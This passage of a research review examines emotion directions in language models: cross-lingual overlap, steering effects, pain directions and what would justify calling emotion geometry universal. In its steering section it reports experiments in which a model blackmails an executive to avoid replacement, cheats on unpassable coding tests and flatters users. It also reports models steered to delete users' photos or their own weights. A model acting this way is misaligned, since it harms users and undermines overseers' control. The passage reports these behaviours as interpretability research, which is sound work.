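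Of the 16,384 features in Gemma's layer 9 dictionary, the English emotion space contains 8,249 and the Chinese one 7,947, with 5,662 in both. Random sets of these sizes would share about 4,000. At layer 31, the spaces are smaller and share 754 features, compared with about 190 by chance. The two spaces clearly overlap at both layers, but an emotion space that contains about half the dictionary must include many features that aren't about emotion. Some of the overlap may come from features that respond to nearly any single word.

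Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on the features and the emotion labels together to produce a three-dimensional map. All three dimensions correlate significantly with valence and arousal ratings, but these correlations are weak evidence that the language model itself has those axes. The training pulls words with the same label together, and words for joy are more pleasant than words for fear, so a map that separates the labels will tend to reflect valence. With 7,178 rated English words, even a correlation of about .05 would be significant. Hollowell's principal components are a stricter test because they don't use the labels.

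A second experiment avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues used the features to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The features common to both emotion spaces predicted ratings about as well as the whole dictionary, and clearly better than the features in neither space. Predictors trained on one language also worked in the other, though less well than in the language they were trained on. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

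This suggests that each model uses some of the same features to represent pleasantness in English and Chinese. The comparison with the remaining features is less informative, because many of those features may rarely respond to isolated words of any kind. A fairer control would use features that respond to words about food or tools in both languages.

*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found less overlap in models that process speech. When the researchers identified emotion-sensitive neurons separately in each language, they found few in common, although the neurons' sensitivity scores had weak to moderate rank correlations across languages. Both results can be true because a cut-off can select different neurons even when the rankings are similar. The difference from Wu and colleagues' findings may also come from using speech, or from comparing neurons instead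 of features.

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tests only positive and negative sentiment, in three models and 11 languages. Steering with a direction built from English words succeeded 62.3 percent of the time in Icelandic, and a direction that combined words from several languages did better. A direction built from English alone therefore seems to miss part of even the simplest emotional distinction in other languages.

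### Models trained on one language

Agreement between languages inside one model doesn't show that each language would produce the same geometry by itself. The model learned both languages with the same parameters, and its training text may include translations or articles on the same topics. A stronger test is to compare models that were each trained on a different single language.

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, made this comparison with RoBERTa models, an older type that represents text but doesn't generate it. They took English phrases such as "I feel joy" for 271 emotions and machine-translated them. For each emotion, they calculated its distances to the others in two models or languages, then correlated the two lists of distances. The table shows the average correlation with English.

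| Language | Separate models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | .22 | .63 |
| Chinese | .21 | .44 |
| Japanese | .06 | .49 |

The agreement is much lower between separate models, which suggests that joint training creates much of the similarity. Havaldar and colleagues argue that multilingual training makes models represent emotions in other languages more like their English counterparts.

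Separate training alone doesn't explain the low scores, because the English and multilingual models were also trained separately and agree at .76 on English phrases. On Spanish phrases, the Spanish and multilingual models agree at only .32, so the Spanish model's .22 with English is not far below its agreement with another model on its own language. The Spanish model might be noisy, or the multilingual model might distort Spanish emotions, but the data don't show which.

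Translation errors could also lower the agreement, although native speakers judged a sample of the phrases adequate. The monolingual models also had different training data, so language wasn't the only difference between them. To repeat the comparison with small generative models, researchers would need to train separate models on English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese text of similar size, quality and subject matter. Two English models trained on separate texts would provide a baseline for how much models differ in the same language.

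### Translated emotions and culture-specific ones

Starting with English categories makes it harder to find emotions that another culture distinguishes differently. Wu and colleagues pair each English category with a Chinese label, and some pairs don't match closely. The label for *awe*, 敬重, means something closer to deep respect, and the one for *disgust*, 厌烦, is closer to being fed up. *Entrapment* becomes 陷阱, an ordinary word for a trap. Such mismatches could make the languages look more different than they are. Leaving out emotions that Chinese speakers distinguish and English speakers don't would make them look more alike. Wu and colleagues mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an emotion that is hard to translate, but their categories include no hard-to-translate emotions from Chinese.

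Havaldar and colleagues tested whether multilingual models reflect a known cultural difference in pride and shame by placing both emotions on a plane of valence and arousal. Psychologists have found that Americans accept pride more readily than Japanese people do, while shame is less undesirable in Japan. In the models, *proud* was slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and *ashamed* slightly less pleasant, as predicted. English pride did not have the higher arousal the researchers expected, and they call the result inconclusive.

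Models' writing also shows cultural gaps. In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home. When they asked in English and told it that it lived in Japan, it described feeling nervous. When they asked in Japanese, it described a fun way to deepen the friendship, which an annotator judged culturally inappropriate. *CULEMO* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for understanding emotions across cultures, cites work in which GPT-3.5 showed little knowledge of how norms for pride and shame differ between the United States and Japan.

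More recent work suggests the problem persists. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports a mismatch between language models and human cultural norms. It also cites research showing that Western cultures tend to value excitement and East Asian cultures calmness. Asking a model to adopt a cultural persona can change which emotion it predicts. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) notes that the writer and the interpreter of a text may come from different cultures. A dataset's emotion labels may therefore reflect the culture of its annotators rather than that of the writers.

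These studies mostly measure models' answers, so they don't show whether the models' internal geometry is culturally biased. A model could represent a difference between American and Japanese pride and still fail to use it in a reply.

If a model represents emotions very similarly across languages, that could be evidence against a match with people, since Jackson and colleagues found that language families group specific emotions very differently. To test whether a model matches Chinese speakers, researchers could collect emotion words from speakers rather than translate an English list, and ask them which emotions are most similar. The researchers could then check whether the model's geometry for Chinese text matches these judgments better than its geometry for English translations does.

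## Whether these directions do what emotions do in people

A model could arrange emotions exactly as people do, and so match what people know about emotions, without matching what emotions do in people. A frightened person has judged something to be dangerous. Their heart beats faster, they notice little besides the threat, they are ready to run, and they calm down only gradually. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 by functions like these. They find partial support for the first, interpreting events, and little for the rest.

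### Interpreting events

Appraisal theorists expect the same event to produce different emotions depending on what it means to the person. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude two messages about the same anniversary party, one from a user whose marriage was going well and one from a user whose marriage was going badly. On the words about the party, which were identical in both messages, activation along the *happy* vector barely differed in early layers. It did differ in late layers, and the difference was still pronounced just before Claude's reply. Like the Tylenol experiment described earlier, this suggests that the vectors respond to what a situation means.

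Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, looked for the same ability in six Llama and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. He wrote 96 scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn nearby. Probes separated these scenes perfectly from neutral ones on the same topics. When telling eight emotions apart, the probes scored slightly lower on these scenes than on texts that contained emotion words, by 1 to 2 percent in the larger models and 5 to 7 percent in the 1-billion-parameter ones.

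Keeman concludes that the models don't just spot keywords. This is true of emotion words, but other words can also indicate an emotion. Using word counts, Hollowell matched about 88 percent of emotions between sets of stories that never named them, and a word like *urn* could help in the same way. Running word counts on the 96 scenes would show how much the models add beyond them.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned word meaning than an emotional process, because in brain-imaging studies the same emotion produces different patterns of activity from one instance to the next. But researchers compute each emotion's vector by averaging over many texts, so they would get a single vector however much the activations varied. The vector is therefore poor evidence that the model represents fear uniformly. A better test would be to measure how much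 activations on individual fearful texts vary around it.

### Body and attention

A language model has no heart rate or hormones, so there is no bodily change to measure. At most, it represents descriptions of bodies, such as the mentions of racing hearts that activate Gemma's fear vectors. Goldenberg and Gross don't consider the lack of a body disqualifying. They compare a language model to a group under threat, which can focus on the danger and decide faster even though no single body contains the group's fear.

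They do expect an emotion to change how a system processes information, and they argue that Claude's emotion vectors don't do this. The computation for each token has a fixed structure, so in their view nothing can narrow Claude's attention or speed up its decisions. They infer this from the architecture rather than from a measurement. The argument is weaker than they suggest because, although the order of the layers is fixed, how much each token draws on earlier tokens depends on the activations, which an emotion vector can change.

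Researchers could steer a small model with a fear vector while it processes a long text containing one threat. If the vector narrows the model's attention, the model should draw more on the words about the threat and answer questions about the rest less accurately. Researchers could also measure decision speed by how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering had a related effect on a model that processes images and text, shifting its threshold for judging something hazardous. Fear can have a similar effect on people.

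### Steering Claude's choices

Emotions also prepare people to act. Steering tests directly whether an emotion direction affects what a model writes, by pushing the activations along it. Probes can't test this because, as Choi and Weber point out, being able to read an emotion from a model's activations doesn't mean that steering will change its output.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in two misconduct scenarios by adding vectors only 5 percent as long as a typical activation. In the first, Claude plays an assistant at a fictional company that is about to replace it, and discovers a damaging secret about the executive in charge. The researchers counted how often it resorted to blackmail, using an early version of the model because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In the second, Claude is asked to write code to pass tests that no honest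 solution can pass, so it must either admit failure or cheat.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on one coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards *desperate* | 72% | 100% |
| Away from *calm* | 66% | 100% |
| Towards *calm* | 0% | 0% |
| Away from *desperate* | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, Claude cheated about 5 percent of the time when pushed strongly away from the *desperate* vector and about 70 percent of the time when pushed equally strongly towards it. In one coding example, Claude cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. This makes it less likely that the vector only made Claude write desperate words and then act in keeping with them.

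The vectors' effects on behaviour must depend on something other than their positions on the valence and arousal axes. Steering Claude towards either *happy* or *sad* reduced blackmail, although the two are at opposite ends of the valence axis. Steering it away from either *nervous* or *calm* increased blackmail, although one is an agitated state and the other a relaxed one.

Pleasant emotions do not reliably improve behaviour either. Steering Claude toward *happy*, *loving* or *calm* made it more likely to flatter users or accept their false beliefs, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher. Weak steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made Claude more likely to expose the secret to the whole company, which left it with nothing to bargain with.

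Sofroniew and colleagues also had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and scored each activity with the Elo system used to rank chess players. Adding the *blissful* vector to the words for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into about a 77 percent preference. Adding the *hostile* vector lowered the score by 303 points. The emotions that predicted Claude's preferences without steering also tended to have the largest effects when added, with a correlation of .85 across 35 vectors.

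This experiment provides weaker evidence about mood, because the researchers steered the model only on the words for half of the activities. That may work like describing those activities as blissful, which would make anyone more likely to choose them. The coding result is stronger evidence, because desperation doesn't indicate whether cheating is a good option.

### Labels, tone and choices in small models

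Most interventions on small models change something closer to the emotion itself than to behaviour. The weakest evidence is a change in activations. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine of its models, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It measured how far activations moved along the target emotion's direction. The changes ranged from 16 in Llama 3.2 3B to 7,591 in Gemma-3 1B, and the paper attributes most of that difference to anisotropy rather than to stronger emotion representations. Adding a vector nearly always moves activations in its direction, so these changes are weak evidence of any effect on behaviour.

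The informal experiment that found valence and arousal axes in Gemma 3 1B has the same limitation. The experimenter added each axis to the model's activations while the model wrote from a neutral prompt. The activations moved along the valence axis but barely changed along the arousal axis, which the experimenter took as evidence that the two can be controlled independently. But when the experimenter removed the valence axis, the activations had a cosine of .73 with it, higher than after any push towards pleasantness. Removal should normally leave a cosine near 0, so the measurement is hard to trust.

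Reichman and colleagues changed which emotion a model names by training a small network for each of nine emotions to adjust activations within the emotional subspace. Before steering, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral named the target emotion in 8 to 11 percent of cases, depending on the model and language group. After steering, the range was 79 to 91 percent. Steering was less reliable for some emotions. On non-English texts, Ministral named sadness in only 47 percent of cases when steered towards it.

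The networks were trained to produce the same labels that were later counted, so a high score was expected. The result would be stronger evidence about the subspace if the networks did much worse when confined to 40 unrelated directions.

The steered models also rewrote texts in the target emotion. The training was meant to preserve meaning, but in one case the rewrite changed the facts along with the tone. The writer of the original tweet waited in line without feeling impatient, but in the angry version they are trying to contain their frustration.

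*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering made models better at recognising emotions. The researchers strengthened a few sparse-autoencoder features selected for their effect on each emotion. Recognition of disgust and surprise, the two emotions the models recognised least well, improved in all seven models, even when the questions were worded differently. Average recognition across all emotions improved in six.

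This is harder to achieve than forcing a label, because a model that always answered "disgust" would get the other emotions wrong. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the models understood the texts better, because if a model gives an answer too rarely, a small push towards that answer can improve its score.

Keeman used activation patching, which copies activations from one text into a model while it processes another. He took activations from texts with emotion words and patched them into models processing his scenes, which had no such words. The models then named the scenes' emotions more accurately, whichever emotion the source text expressed. If the patches had carried a specific emotion, activations from a joyful text should have pushed a grieving scene towards joy. Keeman concludes that they carry a general signal that something emotional is happening, which models process separately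 from the particular emotion. This interpretation holds only if patches from neutral texts don't help in the same way.

A change in a model's decisions would be stronger evidence than a label. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered a model along a direction from pain to pleasure while it made choices involving descriptions of both. This shifted its preference between two numbered answers, with the largest effect in late layers. Because the choices were about pain and pleasure, the result doesn't show that the direction affects unrelated decisions, as desperation affected Claude's coding. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such experiments need careful control of context and persona, since either can change a decision without any emotion.

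### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tested whether the pain direction mentioned earlier affects unrelated choices in models that anyone can download. They found the direction in each of 25 models by averaging the model's activations on sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, then subtracting the average on controls such as fear, other negative emotions and painless bodily sensations.

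Most of what the pain direction represents is shared with other unpleasant states, although a consistent part specific to pain remains. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured all the directions against neutral sentences, the pain direction had an average cosine of .58 with fear and .77 with negative emotion. The original cosines were only .12 and .21, partly because sentences about fear and negative emotion had been subtracted to compute the pain direction.

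Adding the direction while a model continued neutral sentences had similar effects in all 25 models. Mild steering produced expressions of discomfort, stronger steering produced statements of worthlessness and failure, and the strongest usually produced repetition or nonsense. The models used almost no bodily language. These were large interventions, since at the standard strength the added vector was about 60 percent as long as the activation, compared with 5 percent for Claude.

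Tagliabue and colleagues based their behavioural test on studies in which injured animals give themselves painkillers. They gave Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters a choice between buttons with different consequences. They first trained the models to stop answering that an AI can't feel pain, so the results may not apply to the public versions.

Steered models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent without steering. They did this even when they got nothing in return. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94 percent of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions didn't fall, so steering had not simply broken the model. Random and fear vectors of the same length had much smaller effects.

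An animal in pain will give something up to get relief. These models chose to cause harm even when it brought no relief, and Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it motivates escape. Pain can also disrupt behaviour in people and animals, but this result does not show the motivation to seek relief, which most clearly distinguishes pain from other kinds of disruption. The models may have acted out the self-loathing character that the same vector produces in text, since such a character might well destroy itself and other things.

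Word patterns explain only part of the direction. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) built a similar direction from fixed word vectors. That direction distinguished pain from everyday statements and from injuries described as painless, but only weakly from intense positive experiences. The language models' own directions made this last distinction in every case.

### Whose emotion, and for how long

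An emotion vector could represent the topic of a text, the state of a character or the state of the model. Most emotion vectors are extracted from stories about fictional people, so the extraction method can't distinguish between these possibilities. In conversations with Claude, emotion vector activations at the end of the user's message and just before the reply correlated at only .11, so the vectors don't simply carry the user's emotion over to Claude. Claude also has separate sets of emotion vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker, which are nearly at right angles to each other.

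Sofroniew and colleagues found much the same vectors when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to Claude's character. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current speaker, whether Claude, the user or a person in a story.

At first, the pain direction seems more tied to the model. Tagliabue and colleagues measured activations just before the model's reply in 420 conversations, in units of each model's standard deviation. Activation along the pain direction averaged .43 when the user mistreated the model and −.60 when the user was suffering. Fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. Fixed word vectors reproduced at most .30 of this 1.03 gap, so vocabulary alone can't explain it.

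When users aimed the same insults at themselves instead of the model, the pain direction rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations. So the target of the insults matters, but the words or the general hostility may matter too. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent the pain of whoever speaks next, since they measure it when the model is about to speak.

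If these directions were states of the model as emotions are states of a person, one might expect the model to be able to report them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models do not report the pain direction when asked about their state while it is active. To separate real detection from guesswork, it also tested models with no injection, with equally disruptive random directions, and with only their own altered text as evidence. The result isn't decisive, because people can also have emotions that they fail to notice or name, but it does make a model's denial of distress weak evidence that the direction is inactive.

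Human emotions also persist. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a longer-lasting state by training a probe to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe was up to 83 percent accurate at distinguishing 15 emotions in dialogues like those in its training data. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

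They suggest that persistence may be the wrong test for this kind of model, because it can look back at earlier text. An assistant could seem sad throughout a conversation by working out the same emotion afresh at each word. Without steering, everything the model carries from one word to the next comes from its parameters and the text. Deleting the upsetting message and its later effects from that text would therefore remove the sadness too, whereas a person can stay upset for hours after forgetting what upset them.

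### Whether models feel anything

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to express itself and behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. They say this doesn't imply subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross think even this term is too strong, because the functions of emotion include a lasting reorganisation of attention and motivation. Neither side's definition requires feeling, so they disagree only about which functions count.

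Some functionalist philosophers hold that a mental state is the role it plays, so a model with the right causal organisation could have emotions, including felt ones, whatever it was made of. On this view, the steering results would be relevant evidence but far from sufficient, because effects on attention are largely untested and studies have not found lasting states.

Other theorists think emotions are fundamentally perceptions of the body. On that view, a language model can't have them, however closely its behaviour resembles ours. Some accounts of pain also rule it out for language models, because they define pain as a representation of a bodily disturbance or a command to protect a body part. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain in these models isn't mainly physical, because steering doesn't produce bodily language, but someone who holds a bodily theory could equally conclude that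 it isn't pain.

Barrett's theory is harder to apply, because it holds that emotions arise when people use learned concepts to interpret signals from the body. A language model may acquire something like the concepts from text, as Sofroniew and colleagues note, but it has no bodily signals to interpret. A supporter of this theory could therefore accept every result about emotion geometry and still deny that the model has emotions.

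The geometry can't show whether these directions do what emotions do in people, because things that clearly feel nothing can have the same geometry. A spreadsheet of Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, for example, contains a perfect map of valence and arousal. The similarity table doesn't determine which end of the valence axis is pleasant, since reversing every vector leaves all the cosines unchanged. Researchers know which end is which from the words attached to the vectors. Part of the difference between pleasure and misery is that people want pleasure to continue and misery to stop, and a table of cosines doesn't capture that.

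Asking a model whether it has feelings is no more reliable. Models learn to describe feelings from text written by people who have them, and further training can teach a model to deny having any. Tagliabue and colleagues used 1,684 training examples to remove such denials from their Qwen models, so a model's answer about whether it can feel pain may depend mainly on its most recent training examples.

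## What evidence would justify the word universal

Researchers who call emotion geometry universal have to specify what stays the same and over what range. Jeong claims that the rank order of 210 cosines is nearly the same in five model families given the same English passages. Reichman and colleagues claim that, within each of five models, emotions keep their directions across texts in six languages. Both papers use the word "universal", but either claim could be false while the other is true.

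The range can vary in at least seven ways: the random starting point of training (the seed), the architecture, the size, the training text, the language, the list of emotions and the extraction method. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which studies models of program code, points out that most research treats universality as a single yes-or-no question. It splits this into separate questions and gets different answers. For example, models agreed on how different languages rank by how much they share, but not on the amount they share. Jeong's rank correlation can detect only the first kind of agreement, because it ignores the size of the similarities.

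Models can also share the same emotion geometry but differ in other properties of their emotion vectors. Hollowell found nearly the same similarities between emotion vectors in all six versions of Gemma 2. He also projected each vector onto the model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens to see how highly the emotion's own word ranked. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical word was in the top 10,000 from the first layer. In the 27B models, it started near the middle of the ranking and reached the top 10,000 only at layer 23 of 46. The projection method may contribute to that difference.

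In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A claim about language models in general is a claim about a population of such instances, so researchers have to infer it from a sample. Jeong's five families are a very small sample. If 45 percent of all families arranged emotions differently, a random sample of five would still include no exceptions about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out an exception rate of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 29 randomly chosen families with no exceptions. Jeong's families also weren't chosen at random, and they probably learned from much of the same web text.

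### Six claims in order of strength

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Emotion is decodable in each model | A model from which no probe can read emotions in new texts better than chance |
| 2. Each model has a low-dimensional emotion subspace | Emotions whose differences need nearly as many directions as there are emotions |
| 3. The arrangements agree up to rotation and scale | Held-out emotions that land nearest the wrong counterparts |
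| 4. The emotions form the same continuous manifold | Texts between two emotions that fall in different places in different models |
| 5. This holds for any competent language learner | One competent model with a reliably different arrangement |
| 6. It is also the human structure | Models that agree with each other but consistently depart from people's judgments |

The first claim says only that the information is present, not how the emotions are arranged.

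The second claim adds that a few directions account for most of the differences between emotions. It should specify how many directions, but even then each model could have its own small subspace. For example, one model might arrange emotions by valence and arousal, and another by valence and dominance.

The third claim is the first to relate one model to another. If *a*(*e*) and *b*(*e*) are the vectors for emotion *e* in models A and B, it says that

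*b*(*e*) ≈ *s* *R* *a*(*e*)

with the same rotation *R* and the same scale *s* for every emotion. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes this standard for interpretability in general, after experiments on toy models and the 70-million-parameter Pythia. It argues that two training runs learn the same features if some rotation makes their directions match. That condition is empty for a single feature, because some rotation takes any direction to any other. It means something only when one rotation has to fit many features at once, and preferably some that played no part in choosing it.

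Claims about a fixed direction would be much harder to defend, even within one model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found nearly the same overall arrangement of emotions throughout layers 22 to 31 of Apertus-8B. Yet when Apertus read its own stories, the cosine between the directions that best tracked valence at any two layers stayed within ±.49. Noise may explain part of this, but a rotation between layers could also change the direction while keeping the arrangement.

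The fourth claim, that the models share the same manifold, also covers the points between the average emotion vectors. One could test it by fitting *R* and *s* on the averages, then applying them to intensity-graded scenes like those described earlier. If the mild scenes fell along a straight line in one model and a curve in the other, the averages could match while the surfaces did not. "The same manifold" also needs a definition. In topology, a circle and an oval are the same manifold because one can be stretched into the other. Unless the fourth claim also requires distances to match, it is in that respect weaker than the third. It has little support so far, because the tests for curvature were inconclusive even within single models.

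The fifth claim is that every competent learner has this same structure. A single exception would refute it, so competence has to be defined independently of emotion. A reasonable measure would be how well a model predicts unseen text. Jeong excluded Gemma-3 1B partly because of its emotion vectors, which doesn't meet this condition.

The sixth claim compares models with people rather than with each other. It conflicts with the fifth in fine detail, because Jackson and colleagues found that language families group emotions too differently for one arrangement to match them all. The two claims are compatible only for coarse features that people share, such as valence and arousal.

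### What psychometricians require

Psychologists have a similar problem when they give a questionnaire in two countries. Before comparing the answers, they test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. In the simplest model, leaving out random error, a person's score on a question is

*x* = *τ* + *λf*

where *f* is the person's level of the trait, such as fear. The loading *λ* says how much the score rises with each unit of fear, and the intercept *τ* is the score of somebody with no fear at all. Suppose that the question is how often people tremble.

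| Group | Score | Mild fear (*f* = 2) | Strong fear (*f* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 1 + *f* | 3 | 5 |
| Second country, different loading | 1 + .5*f* | 2 | 3 |
| Second country, different intercept | *f* | 2 | 4 |

Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same traits, or factors, in both countries. All three rows could pass, since trembling reflects fear in each. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so the second row fails. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts too, so the third row fails. In that row, a difference of two units of fear still produces a difference of two points, but two equally frightened groups get different average scores. A researcher comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the second country are less afraid.

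To compare two language models this way, we can treat each model as a country, each text as a person, and the reading along each emotion vector as the answer to a question. Configural invariance means that the readings reflect the same factors, such as valence and arousal, in both models. Metric invariance means that making a text more unpleasant raises the fear reading in the same proportion to the other readings in both models. Scalar invariance means that a neutral text gives the same readings in both.

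A Procrustes fit is stricter than metric invariance in one way. Metric invariance allows the people in one country to vary more on one factor, while a Procrustes fit can't stretch arousal without stretching valence. Neither Procrustes alignment nor a similarity table can detect a difference in intercepts, because researchers subtract the overall average from the emotion vectors before using either method.

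The intercepts matter most for practical uses. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* suggests that if emotion representations are universal, monitoring them could give early warning of unwanted internal states in different models. An engineer might set an alarm to go off when the *desperate* reading passes .2. Copying that threshold to another model would be safe only if neutral and desperate texts gave similar readings in both, which identical emotion geometry doesn't guarantee.

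Hollowell has some evidence that readings shift even when the geometry doesn't. He applied the instruct model's vectors to the base and instruct versions of each Gemma 2 model as they processed 500 neutral dialogues. At 27B, instruction tuning lowered the readings for *nostalgic*, *regretful* and *guilty* most and raised those for *resigned*, *docile* and *indifferent*. The pattern of shifts at 27B correlated at only .23 with the pattern at 2B and .17 with the one at 9B. The shifts are small, averaging .005 to .015 in cosine depending on model size and layer depth, and he did not preregister the analysis. The analysis also doesn't show whether the zero point moved or the instruct models interpreted the dialogues differently. Texts that human readers rate as equally neutral would help distinguish these explanations.

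A scale can also pass an invariance test on most questions and fail it on a few. Psychometricians call this partial invariance and often accept it if they can identify the exceptions. Hollowell found a possible parallel for emotions when he aligned the valence and arousal plane of each base model with that of its instruct version and ranked 171 emotions by how far they had moved. *Regretful* was among the five that moved most at every model size, and *guilty* was among the top six. The full rankings at 2B and 27B correlated at .81. Tuning therefore seems to move some emotions more than others in a fairly consistent way, which an average agreement score would not show.

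### The universality hypothesis in interpretability

The word "universal" came into this literature from research on image models. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In*, as a speculative claim, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a direction that represents something, such as a curve in an image, and a circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared this similarity to the shared anatomy of animals and said it held across datasets and architectures.

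Gurnee and colleagues (2024) devised a numerical test of universality for single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied this test to five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They recorded the neurons' activity over 5 million tokens and, for each neuron in one copy, found the neuron in another copy whose activity correlated with it most strongly. For a baseline, they used a random rotation to mix the second copy's neurons together and again took the highest correlation. A neuron counted as universal if its original correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

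| Required margin over the baseline | Neurons that count as universal |
|---|---|
| .4 | 11.3% |
| .5 | 5.7% |
| .6 | 2.4% |

These figures come from the latest of three points in training. About 94 percent of neurons fail the main test, even among copies that differ in little besides their starting point, and the share that passes depends heavily on the threshold. The universal neurons also seemed to matter more, since switching them off changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off the others changed them little. According to one passage in the paper, this second group contained all the non-universal neurons. That is hard to believe, since they are the vast majority. The method section mentions control neurons, so the comparison may have used fewer.

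Matching single neurons is a stricter test than matching emotion vectors up to rotation. Two models can represent the same features along different combinations of neurons. Hardly any neurons would then match, but the features could be arranged identically. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* predicts that measures based on activations should look universal after alignment, while measures based on individual parameters should not.

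Trott lists five ways two mechanisms can correspond: they can do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same stage of training, interact with other parts in the same way, or have the same geometry. He tested depth and timing on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly every case, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their depth was much less consistent. A single curve for all sizes accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token.

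Emotion vectors show a similar split between geometry and depth, since valence peaks early in Gemma-4-E4B and late in Apertus-8B. As a further test, Reichman and colleagues suggest that future work examine when the vectors emerge during training. If separate models first distinguished pleasant from unpleasant emotions and only later calm from agitated ones, they would share a developmental order, whether or not their final arrangements matched.

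Trott also suggests that mechanisms are likely to generalize if they are closely tied to predicting tokens and not defined in advance by human concepts. Attending to the previous token meets both conditions. Emotion vectors meet at most the first, because researchers choose the emotion words and then look for a vector for each.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes weak from strong universality. Under weak universality, models converge on the same algorithms even if they encode them in different internal representations. Strong universality would let detailed findings transfer more readily from one model to another. The claim about emotion geometry concerns the representations themselves, so evidence of similar behavior isn't enough. Reichman and colleagues' steering raised the rate at which models named the target emotion by roughly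 50 percentage points on Hindi stories and by more than 80 on German plays, even though they found more distortion in these texts. That result would fit weak universality, but it provides little evidence about whether the emotions are arranged in the same way.

### A study that could decide the matter

A decisive study would train its own models, because the ones available for download differ in too many ways. It could use four languages, two separate text collections per language, two architectures and three seeds, for a total of 48 models. Each collection would exclude translations, passages in other languages and psychology texts that explain valence and arousal.

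Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would take 83 hours to train each model, or about 4,000 hours for all 48. A university laboratory could do this, though models this small might not represent subtler emotions well.

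The seeds provide the baseline that Jeong's comparison lacks. The table shows three invented sets of results and what they would mean.

| What differs between two models | Universal | Bound to a language | Bound to a collection of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| The collection, in one language | .88 | .87 | .50 |
| The language | .86 | .45 | .40 |

Native speakers would write a separate set of test stories for each model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* recommends texts that don't come from a language model. Researchers would also test some pairs of models on each other's texts. If agreement between the models rose, the texts would account for some of the difference between them. If it didn't, the difference would come from the models themselves.

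Separate texts also add noise, which lowers every correlation. Each model should therefore read two independent sets of texts, so that researchers can measure how well the two resulting similarity tables agree. If *r* is the correlation between two different models' tables, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the correlations between each model's own two tables, the correlation without noise would be about *r*/√(*q*₁*q*₂). With *r* = .60 and both *q*₁ and *q*₂ at .75, the estimate is .80. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ were only .62, the estimate would be .97, which is almost perfect agreement.

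The study would hold out whole groups of similar emotions at a time, as Hollowell did in one check. A comparison across languages would also need matched emotion words, which bilingual speakers could choose before anyone extracts a vector. Words without a close translation would have to stay out of the map, but researchers could still compare their positions with judgments from speakers of the language.

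**Agreement after removing valence.** If two models still agreed strongly after valence was removed from their emotion vectors, they would share more than the difference between pleasant and unpleasant. Researchers can remove valence by subtracting the part of each number in the vectors that rises or falls in proportion to human valence ratings. In the four-emotion toy example used earlier to compare models, this changes the correlation between the two similarity tables from .88 to −.50.

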